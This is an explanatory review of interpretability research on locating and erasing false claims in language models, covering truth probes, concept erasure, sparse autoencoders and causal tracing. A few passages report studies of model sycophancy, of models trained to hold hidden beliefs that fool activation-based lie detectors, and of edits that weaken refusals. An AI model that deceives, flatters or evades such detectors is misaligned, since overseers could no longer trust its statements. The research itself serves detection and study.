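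The relative strength of the two directions also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative city statements ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. A developer who erased a "truth direction" from an early layer might therefore erase information about whether a statement's terms are associated, rather than whether the statement is true.

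### Several kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models have one truth direction or many by testing Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth and two types of lie.

| Domain | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
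| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps its own answer, which the user shares | The model drops its own answer for the user's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The prompt asks for dishonesty, and the statement is false | The prompt asks for dishonesty, and the statement is true |

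The ethical set had 4,000 examples. The other four types of truth had about 1,200 each, which a language model wrote and the researchers filtered. For the sycophantic set, the researchers gave Llama science questions from a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. Llama switched from its own answer to the user's 8.5 per cent of the time.

Each probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two types of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it ranked most pairs backwards. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer between two domains is not evidence against a general truth direction, because a probe trained on one domain may fail to find it.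 They propose that models contain a spectrum of truth directions, from ones that work for all types of statement to ones that work for only one.

They also found a measure that predicts which probes will transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes treats all 8,192 dimensions of the activation equally, although the activations vary mainly along fewer than a hundred. The Mahalanobis cosine weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

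cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, if the activations have two dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, the probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because they have the same weight in the dimension where the data vary most.

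The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. The closer fit is partly expected, because when b is the probe from the test domain, the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Since b is almost perfect there, any probe whose scores agree with b's must also do well. The result still matters for entanglement, because it means that two truth directions with an ordinary cosine near zero may separate the same statements.

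Post-training seems to make some of these directions less similar. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues found the same change in the two Qwen models they tested only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

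### How erasure works

To isolate directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues used two methods of concept erasure, which changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer read a given property. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, repeats three steps:

1. Train a probe and scale its weights w to length one.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (w·x)w, so that nothing remains along w.
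3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and start again.

Each round of training a probe and projecting out its weight vector w yields a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but the number of rounds isn't a count of separate truth signals. w usually points in a different direction from δ, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, so part of δ remains after the projection, and the next probe can use it.

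LEACE removes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, by any of the usual (convex) measures of error, exactly when these averages are equal. A linear probe's average score over all true statements equals its score for their average activation, and the same holds for false statements. If the two average activations are equal, the probe's average scores for the two classes are too. Any remaining spread in the scores then cannot bring the error below that of a constant guess.

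Many transformations would make the averages equal. LEACE finds the smallest such change in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average μ and whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. Find the direction in this whitened space that correlates with the true or false label, and take the part of each vector that lies along it.
3. Undo the whitening for that part and subtract it from the original activation.

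For a property with only two values, the whole procedure reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

This moves both the average true activation and the average false activation to μ. The simple projection described earlier, which subtracts the part of x along a single direction, is a special case. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this projection equals LEACE when the activations are already centred and whitened.

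The guarantee covers only linear probes, and even then not under every metric. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can have the same average for true and false statements and still be informative under AUROC. Suppose that after erasure a quarter of the true statements score 3, the rest score −1, and every false statement scores 0. Both averages are 0, yet a false statement outranks a true one 75 per cent of the time.

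### What the two erasure experiments isolated

In their first experiment, Ying and colleagues applied INLP in stages. They trained probes on all the domains together and projected out the resulting directions, then did the same for groups of related domains, and finally looked for directions in each domain alone. The first general direction was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the domain. After they removed the shared directions, most domains still had directions that were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others. General and domain-specific directions therefore both exist, even though ordinary probes find mixtures of the two.

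In the second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions between these extremes. They used LEACE to erase what predicted truth in one of the five types, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other types kept their scores in their own domains, so they did not depend on what LEACE had removed. But they no longer transferred to other domains as before. Some still worked in certain domains and failed completely in others, and the pattern of failures changed with the type erased.

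The likely explanation is that types of truth share directions in overlapping groups. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of such groups to the scores, it assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains. This is weaker evidence than the mathematical validation they present it as, because their model favours sharing. It penalises total capacity and counts a direction only once, even if several domains use it. The selective failures are better evidence because they do not depend on that model.

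The second experiment is partly encouraging for developers because erasing the truth signal for one type of statement left the signals for the other types readable. But the five types differ far more than two medical claims do, so the experiment provides no evidence that a developer could erase the signal for a claim about vaccines and keep it for the rest of medicine.

### Whether models use what probes read

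Researchers test use by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and measuring how the model's answers change. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, not the 70-billion one, on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5 per cent. Steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7 per cent. The changes were largest on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer, and steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

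The general direction failed because it raised the probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. Ying and colleagues suggest that probes can combine several specific directions into a general one, even though only the specific ones affect the output. A more mundane explanation they mention is that the general direction mixes in sycophancy, while the test contains only factual questions. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. These effects are too small to show that models never use a general truth direction.

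The evidence closest to real misinformation comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on the correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using eleven models of up to 14 billion parameters. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97. They also asked four of the models to rate the probability that an answer was true. These ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than the probes did, scoring 0.44 to 0.64 compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes on the same models. On ordinary questions, a model's own ratings did about as well as probes on its activations.

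It is less clear that the probes detect falsity. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length and several other superficial cues, but a probe trained on labelled myths could learn to detect whether a statement sounds like a popular myth. The poor transfer of probes trained only on TruthfulQA is consistent with that. They averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions and claims, far below the transfer that Ying and colleagues found among their five tidy types. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models.

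Steering along the TruthfulQA direction had some influence on the models' answers. In Qwen2-7B, steering one way lowered the error rate on misconception questions from 56 to 52 per cent at best, and steering the other way raised it to 61 per cent. Steering along a random direction changed it by less than a point. Five other models showed similar effects.

### Where truth directions stop working

A truth direction also depends on how the researcher presents the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for a bare statement with those for the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular in some layers. Directions from differently worded instructions were much more similar to each other. A developer who finds a truth direction in plain text might miss the one that matters when a user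 asks whether a claim is true.

Probes did even worse on statements that require counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on a version with two cities scored 0.57. Both versions require the same kind of fact, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, although the difference in length may have caused part of it. In arithmetic, probes did well on sums with one operation and much worse on sums with two or three. These results come from models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and may not hold for larger ones.

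Vicidomini studied 14 models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer and asked how much of the truth signal fits on a single axis. The axis is the dominant direction in the differences between paired true and false sentences. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the answer depended on the material:

| Material | AUROC of the single axis | AUROC of a full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
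| 250 pairs of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs mixing facts and TruthfulQA questions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model completed only 32 per cent of a sample of the obscure facts correctly, which may explain why the axis worked less well on them. The much larger gap in the last row suggests that different kinds of material need different axes. Vicidomini therefore fitted a separate truth axis to each of 33 categories, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. The angles between these axes followed a similar pattern in all 14 models.

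An axis fitted to several categories together can also mostly reflect just one of them. In an earlier version of the analysis, with eight categories, the supposedly general axis of a Qwen model had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for one category, the continent a place belongs to. Erasing it would mostly have erased a signal about continents. Vicidomini, an independent researcher, reports several failed predictions and withdrawn interpretations alongside these findings, and nobody appears to have replicated the work yet.

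Probes work even less well on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) built 13 models whose written reasoning confirmed that they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors that read activations performed much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. If a probe no longer detects a false belief after an attempt to remove it, that is therefore only weak evidence that the belief is gone.

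### What erasing truth would do to a false claim

Suppose a developer wants to remove the claim that vaccines cause autism and erases a general truth direction g. Write the activation of a sentence as

x = c + s·g

where c stands for everything the sentence says and s is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Erasing g leaves c, apart from any part of it that happens to lie along g. The topic and the proposition therefore mostly survive, and true sentences lose their marker along with the false ones. The operation never singles out vaccines.

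The effect of erasing g depends on whether the model uses it. If it does not, as the steering results of Ying and colleagues suggest, the model behaves as before and may still assert the claim. If it does, the model may become worse at telling true from false on every subject. In both cases the model still stores the claim. The theory of Ravfogel and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. In their account, the truth direction appears after the model has compared an answer in the text with a stored one, so erasing the direction would delete the result of the comparison but leave both answers.

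Cho and colleagues tested this kind of erasure on misconceptions. In five models, removing the correctness direction lowered detection to between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. This result doesn't show whether the models had lost the misconceptions, because it measures only what a probe could still read. The steering experiment is a better guide to behaviour. Pushing Qwen2-7B away from the correct side made it give more wrong answers, so interfering with this signal can make a model's misinformation worse.

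Erasing the truth direction for only one domain would limit the damage but not solve the problem. If a developer erased the direction for medicine, the model might still judge claims about geography correctly, but it would have a weaker signal for separating good medical advice from bad, and rebutting the claim about vaccines depends on that signal.

Moving a claim along the truth direction is more promising than erasing the direction. Marks and Tegmark edited activations so that LLaMA-2 models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A similar edit could in principle push the claim about vaccines towards "false" while keeping its content, so the model could still discuss and reject it. But the edit would have to apply only to texts that contain the claim, and a truth probe cannot find those texts because its training labels mark whether statements are true, not what they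 are about. Finding the claim would require labels that separate texts that assert it from texts that deny it, report it or discuss the same subject.

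## Sparse autoencoders: whether a false claim has a feature of its own

Unlike probes, which can find only the distinctions a researcher has labelled in advance, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If a feature were active whenever, and only when, a text asserted that vaccines cause autism, a developer could suppress it and leave the rest of the model alone. The removal experiments with SAEs don't test this directly. Researchers removed news topics, subjects such as Harry Potter, invented people and private numbers, but didn't try to separate a false claim from its denial.

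### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ + c

Here d₁ to dₖ are the directions of the k features, and W, b and c are also learned. The dictionary is much larger than the activation. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, one widely used set of SAEs has 24,576 features per layer. Training minimises

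|x − x′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the term with λ pushes most of the strengths to zero. In practice, perhaps a hundred features are active at a time. The loss doesn't measure truth, so a false claim gets its own feature only if that helps the SAE reconstruct activations with few features.

To find the features of a concept, researchers usually compare how active each one is on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, score each feature by

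mean strength on target texts / (mean strength on other texts + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They select the features with high scores, call them S, and change the activation to

x − α · (sum of zᵢdᵢ over the features i in S)

where α sets how strongly to suppress them. The subtraction changes nothing when the features are inactive. Some methods instead edit the list z and replace x with the reconstruction, but the reconstruction is never exact. Zehavi and colleagues found that this replacement harmed performance on material they wanted to keep, even before they removed any feature.

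Which features score highest depends heavily on the "other texts" used for comparison. If those texts are about cooking, the highest-scoring features will be those for vaccines and autism in general. As with probes, isolating the claim itself would require comparison texts that deny or report it.

### Features labelled "misinformation"

Neuronpedia is an online catalogue of SAE features. Language models wrote most of the feature labels. EleutherAI describes the usual procedure, in which a model reads texts that activate a feature, looks for a pattern in the activating tokens and writes an explanation.

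Neuronpedia gives two labels for one feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "phrases related to misinformation or deception", and GPT-4o mini labelled it as instances of the word "misleading" and its variants. The narrower label fits better, because the feature makes tokens such as "misleading", "misled" and "deceive" more probable and is active on only 0.026 per cent of tokens. A layer 5 feature, also labelled as misinformation and deception, makes "positives", "negatives", "accuser" and "false" more probable. It looks like a feature for the word "false", which would be active on a medical paper's report of false positives.

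Feature labels for newer models can be just as uncertain. Neuronpedia lists one label for a feature in Gemma 2 9B about deception and false information in politics, and another about political conspiracy theories and inflammatory rhetoric. The second label might cover both texts that assert false claims and texts that discuss them. But it describes a genre, and a false claim written like a medical leaflet might not activate such a feature at all.

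These features seem to track talk about falsehood, or a style of political writing, more than false claims themselves. A word like "misleading" appears in "It is misleading to say that vaccines cause autism" but not in "Vaccines cause autism", so suppressing the GPT-2 feature could damage the rebuttal more than the claim. Labels and promoted tokens are only indirect evidence, though. A better test would measure the feature's activation on assertions, denials and reports of the same false claims, and on true sentences with similar wording. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) tests automatic feature explanations in a similar way, using closely related sentences as counterexamples, and finds that the explanations tend to be too broad.

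### When a label does not predict the effect

A label can describe the texts that activate a feature without predicting the effect of changing that feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, 2026) studied features that were active when small models talked about being an AI. They steered the models with each feature's direction, multiplied by coefficients ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

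In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was labelled roughly "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 97.2 per cent of answers to questions about the model's interests contained a disclaimer. Steering with a coefficient of −200, about a quarter of the activation's typical length, reduced the share to 61.1 per cent. It also increased the share of answers in which the model spoke as a collective "we" from 5.6 per cent to 100 per cent, while the text stayed as varied and fluent as before. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's terms, the label described the feature's activation regime, the range in which it normally operates, but not its causal axis, which covers everything that changes when the activation is moved along the feature's direction.

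There is little evidence that this is common. A similar feature in Qwen3 1.7B replaced disclaimers with musings about contemplation, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent case. Still, one clean example shows that developers can't infer from a feature's label what a model will do when they suppress the feature, since the model might make the same claim in other words.

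Suppressing several features together can also cause damage that tests of single features miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features associated with philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. At a moderate coefficient, suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers were laid out like a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of some of the content. The same damage appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers when they distorted the activations by the same amount in random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features caused other kinds of damage but never this one. If a false claim is spread over several features, a developer would have to test the effect of suppressing them together.

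### Why dictionary size changes the answer

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary divides into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a single feature for vaccines might split into separate features for vaccine research, vaccination campaigns and the autism controversy.

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature is inactive on some of the texts it seems to cover because a more specific feature represents the general content there too. The sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose p is the direction for vaccines and q a perpendicular direction for the link with autism, both of length one, and a text has the activation p + q. Using two features, each with strength 1, gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the direction (p + q)/√2 reconstructs the activation equally well with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, the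 SAE can lower its loss by using the combined feature on these texts and leaving the vaccine feature off.

This would mislead a developer in two ways. Suppressing the vaccine feature would miss the texts about autism. The combined feature would cover those texts, but suppressing it would remove p along with q, so the model would lose information about vaccines whenever the link with autism came up. The combined feature would seem specific to the claim because the SAE had merged the claim with its topic.

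Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Leask and colleagues, who found no basic set of features that stays the same across dictionary sizes. The GPT-2 features are consistent with this. In a dictionary of only 3,072 features, one that Neuronpedia labels as misinformation, deception and false information is active on 1.225 per cent of tokens, 47 times as often as the "misleading" feature. It also promotes more varied tokens, including "falsely", "excuse", "pretext" and "concoct". The two features come from different layers, though, so dictionary size may not explain the whole difference.

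Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, suggest that dictionary size may matter less. They compared four sizes for Gemma 2 2B, the largest eight times the smallest, and found that the features active on 500 facts were distributed in much the same way across layers and positions in the dictionary. But this doesn't show that the features meant the same thing, and Chen and colleagues describe features as splitting into finer ones as the dictionary grows. So whether a false claim has its own feature depends partly on the SAE, and the answer could differ between dictionaries for the same model.

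### Removing topics by suppressing features

The results of removal experiments depend on both which features researchers suppress and how they suppress them. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one class of text at a time from Gemma 2 2B, such as sports in a set of news articles or nouns in a set of words. They tested for side effects on the other classes in the set and on general text prediction.

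Many of the features were active for several classes, but at different strengths. In the part-of-speech data, all four classes shared about 18 per cent of their 80 most active features in an SAE with 16,000 features. For the model's own neurons, the individual numbers in its activations, the figure was about 38 per cent. Setting a shared feature to zero removes it from every class. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore proposed a partial method that multiplies a feature's strength z by 1 − π, where

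π = P(z | target class) / sum of P(z | class) over all classes

If a strength of 50 is three times as likely in sports articles as in each of the other three kinds of news, π is 3/6, so the method halves the feature. The method barely changes a strength that hardly ever occurs in sports articles.

Setting features to zero was the worst of five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons on SAEs. On news topics, with a dictionary of 65,000 features, the new method reduced the model's confidence in the target topic by 0.44 more than its confidence in the other topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. For full masking, the difference was 0.006. Full masking also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.76, while the new method raised it by 0.23. However, both methods reduced accuracy on the target topic by about 0.60 more than on the others. Larger dictionaries generally made removal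 more selective.

Partial suppression depends on a feature having different distributions in the two classes, which may not be true of a claim and its denial. If the feature had the same distribution in both, π would be one half at every strength, and the method would halve the feature in both the false sentence and its rebuttal.

### Removing subjects from the parameters

Suppressing activations leaves the stored knowledge in place, so Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, used SAE features to edit parameters. Their method, PISCES, works on the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are the parts of each layer thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

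output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

The input determines the weights a, while the vectors v are parameters. Since the outputs are sums of these vectors, an SAE trained on the outputs can also break down the vectors themselves. PISCES has four steps:

1. Find features that promote tokens related to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Find the stored vectors that contain those features strongly.
3. Set the features to negative values in those vectors.
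4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed knowledge of eleven subjects, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, one subject at a time. To test nearby knowledge, they asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after removing Harry Potter. They also tested whether the removed knowledge came back when they fine-tuned the edited model on texts about the subject that did not contain the answers. The table compares PISCES with RMU and ELM, two unlearning methods that fine-tune the model. Every score is a percentage of the original model's score.

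| Model | Method | Removed subject | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Removed subject after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

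PISCES and RMU performed almost equally on Llama except in the fine-tuning test, where PISCES did much better. Even so, fine-tuning brought accuracy on the removed subject back to more than half of its original level in both models. PISCES lowered Llama's score by 0.6 per cent on general knowledge but by 12.4 per cent on subjects similar to the removed one, as one would expect if related subjects share features. A general benchmark alone would have missed most of this damage.

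PISCES works best when the SAE has a feature that clearly matches the subject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found such features for golf, baseball and Ireland, where the method did well, but not for uranium, where it did worse. In Gemma, the better the features matched the subject, the lower the model's accuracy on it after removal (a correlation of −0.72, though from only eleven subjects). Using more features tended to reduce general knowledge, probably because each rebuilt vector adds a small error. A single false claim is much narrower than golf, so finding a clean feature for it is presumably less likely.

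### Removing single facts and people

Chen and colleagues studied single facts and found that suppressing only the most active SAE feature reduced the probability of a correct answer by about 60 per cent, around three times the effect of suppressing the most active neuron. This suggests that recalling a fact can depend heavily on very few features. But they did not require the chosen features to be inactive on other facts, so a chosen feature might serve every question of the same type.

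FeatureErase is a removal method that uses SAE features to decide which individual MLP weights to set to zero. It was tested on Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number. After the removal, the models failed on about 80 per cent of questions about the facts and 70 per cent of reworded ones, compared with about 65 and 25 per cent when the weights were chosen by neuron. They still answered about 70 per cent of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for the neuron method. Unrelated questions are an easy test, however, because the knowledge most at risk when a model loses someone's social security number is probably that person's other details, such as an address.

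Zehavi and colleagues offer an explanation for why ordinary SAEs struggle with narrow targets. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, the reconstruction loss is roughly

sum of Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

where Eⱼ is the average squared length of component j and Cⱼ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, they compared the three strongest directions in ordinary text with the three strongest that remained in the target texts after they had removed the ordinary ones. The squared lengths differed by a factor of 329. At that ratio, capturing another 0.3 per cent of the background lowers the loss as much as capturing the whole target. Training therefore gives the SAE little reason to represent the target separately, even though the model may need it to answer questions.

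Their method, SCALPEL, changes what the SAE is trained to do. They wrote many versions of the texts about each target, keeping names, dates and other key facts fixed, and added a contrastive term to the loss:

−log(A / (A + B))

A measures how similar a token's features are to those of other tokens from texts about the same target, and B measures how similar they are to the features of background texts. Lowering this contrastive term makes the features consistent within a target and different from the background. SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into shared and target-specific features, and suppresses only the target-specific ones. The five most selective features for each target were about 1.9 times as active on the target as on the background in a standard SAE, 4.0 times with the contrastive term alone, and 24.5 times with the divided dictionary.

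Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, by removing information about some authors and measuring how much the model retained about the others. This is a harder test than asking unrelated questions because the texts about all the authors share a style and format. At the same level of forgetting, SCALPEL preserved far more knowledge of the remaining authors than a standard SAE did, and it was competitive with RMU and another method that changes the weights. SCALPEL leaves the weights unchanged, so the information stays in the model and only the filter blocks it.

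Even this test is easier than separating a false claim from its rebuttal. An SAE can tell two authors apart by their names, but names don't distinguish the claim about vaccines from its denial. A developer could use denials as the background texts, so that the contrastive term rewards features that distinguish assertions from denials. However, SCALPEL's experiments covered only whole authors, and it is unclear whether a layer would represent this difference strongly enough for the SAE to learn it.

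### Components that serve truthfulness and safety

Removing false content can also affect behaviour unrelated to the topic. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) studied attention heads in Llama 3 8B, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads that contributed to false answers also helped the model refuse harmful requests. Methods that made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA also made it more likely to comply with such requests.

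Truthfulness and safety don't necessarily conflict, however. Mahmoud and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of these heads, identified separate directions for hallucination and refusal, and protected the refusal directions during further fine-tuning. They report that the model kept its refusals without hallucinating more. The directions were separable enough to be useful, even though the heads as a whole were entangled. Anyone who removes misinformation by changing such heads should therefore test refusals as well as knowledge.

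### The case against sparse autoencoders

Several comparisons from 2025 suggest that SAEs may not be worth using. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found no practical advantage in using SAE features for sparse probing, in which a classifier predicts a property from a small number of features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite findings that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do, and that improvements in the usual measures of SAE quality do not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

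The probing result weakens the idea that SAEs isolate concepts that are tangled together in the raw activations. If they did this well, a probe on a few SAE features should outperform a probe on the raw activations. The result is less decisive for removal, where a developer also needs to know what else will be removed. An SAE offers an imperfect breakdown that the developer can inspect, whereas an ordinary probe gives a single direction without showing what it contains.

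Defenders of SAEs reply that researchers have often chosen the wrong features. Arad and colleagues found that the features most active on a concept in the input are rarely the ones that promote it in the output. They argue that SAEs steer models well when researchers choose features by their effect on the output. PISCES chooses its features this way, which may partly explain its results. SCALPEL supports a different reply, that the problem is training SAEs only to reconstruct activations.

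Neither reply addresses how researchers measure success. Common checks for broken text look for very short outputs and simple loops. In the Qwen experiment with disclaimers, such a check found no broken answers at a coefficient of 500, although word variety had fallen to 46 per cent of its normal level and most answers repeated phrases. Some reports of precise steering may therefore describe models that were already damaged.

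## Causal interventions: whether a claim is stored in one place

A feature can be active whenever a model reads a claim and still have no influence on the model's answers. To test for influence, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change one part of the model's computation, leave the rest alone and measure how the output changes. If changing a few components stopped a model from asserting that vaccines cause autism and had no other effect, it would be reasonable to say that the claim is stored in those components. Most of the evidence concerns simpler material, such as which city a landmark is in, which sport an athlete plays and the personal details of invented people.

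### Ablation, patching and tracing on one prompt

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which a model gives the completion "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply, the model needed that component for this prompt.

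Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into the same place in another. For example, copying an activation from a prompt about the Space Needle into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" tests whether that activation is enough to change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Seattle".

Causal tracing is a form of patching in which both runs use the same prompt:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
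2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noised run, but restore the saved activation at one token and layer, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns:

recovery = (P(restored) − P(noised)) / (P(normal) − P(noised))

If the restored activation raised the probability to 0.46, the recovery would be about one half. Doing this for every token and layer produces a map of where the information passes through the model. The map is blurred because researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example). A restored activation also contains whatever earlier layers put into it, so a high recovery at layer 15 doesn't prove that the weights of layer 15 store the fact.

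### How ROME chose a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. On average, the MLPs in early to middle layers had the largest effects, at the last token of the subject (for example, the end of "Space Needle"). Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes a single MLP in that range. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the default is layer 6.

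As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats a weight matrix W in the MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k* is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then adds a matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k* is approximately v*. The simplest matrix that does this is

Δ = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*·k*)

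For any other key k, the output of W then changes by

Δk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*·k) / (k*·k*)

The side effect grows with the overlap between the two keys, as it does for erased directions. ROME uses statistics about the keys of other subjects to limit this effect.

An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so a sentence that begins with "Vaccines" produces the same key at that token whether it continues "cause autism" or "prevent measles". Editing the false claim at that token therefore changes what later layers receive in both cases. The model keeps the true claim only if those layers use the new value differently in the two sentences.

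When Meng and colleagues tried edits at various layers and tokens, those at the last token of the subject in the middle layers worked best, as the average tracing results had suggested. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the new answer in GPT-J every time, but it also made the model answer nearly 90 per cent of prompts about neighbouring subjects incorrectly. The success of ROME seemed to confirm that tracing finds where a model stores its facts.

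### Why tracing does not predict where to edit

Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact instead of on average. They tested GPT-J on 652 facts it already knew, drawn from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs simple facts with false alternatives. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the usual editing range, but ROME could still overwrite them at layer 6.

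Facts that tracing placed more strongly at layer 6 were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing strength and editing success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for paraphrases, effects on neighbouring facts, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. It held when Hase and colleagues erased facts instead of replacing them, the task closest to unlearning. Across all their editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

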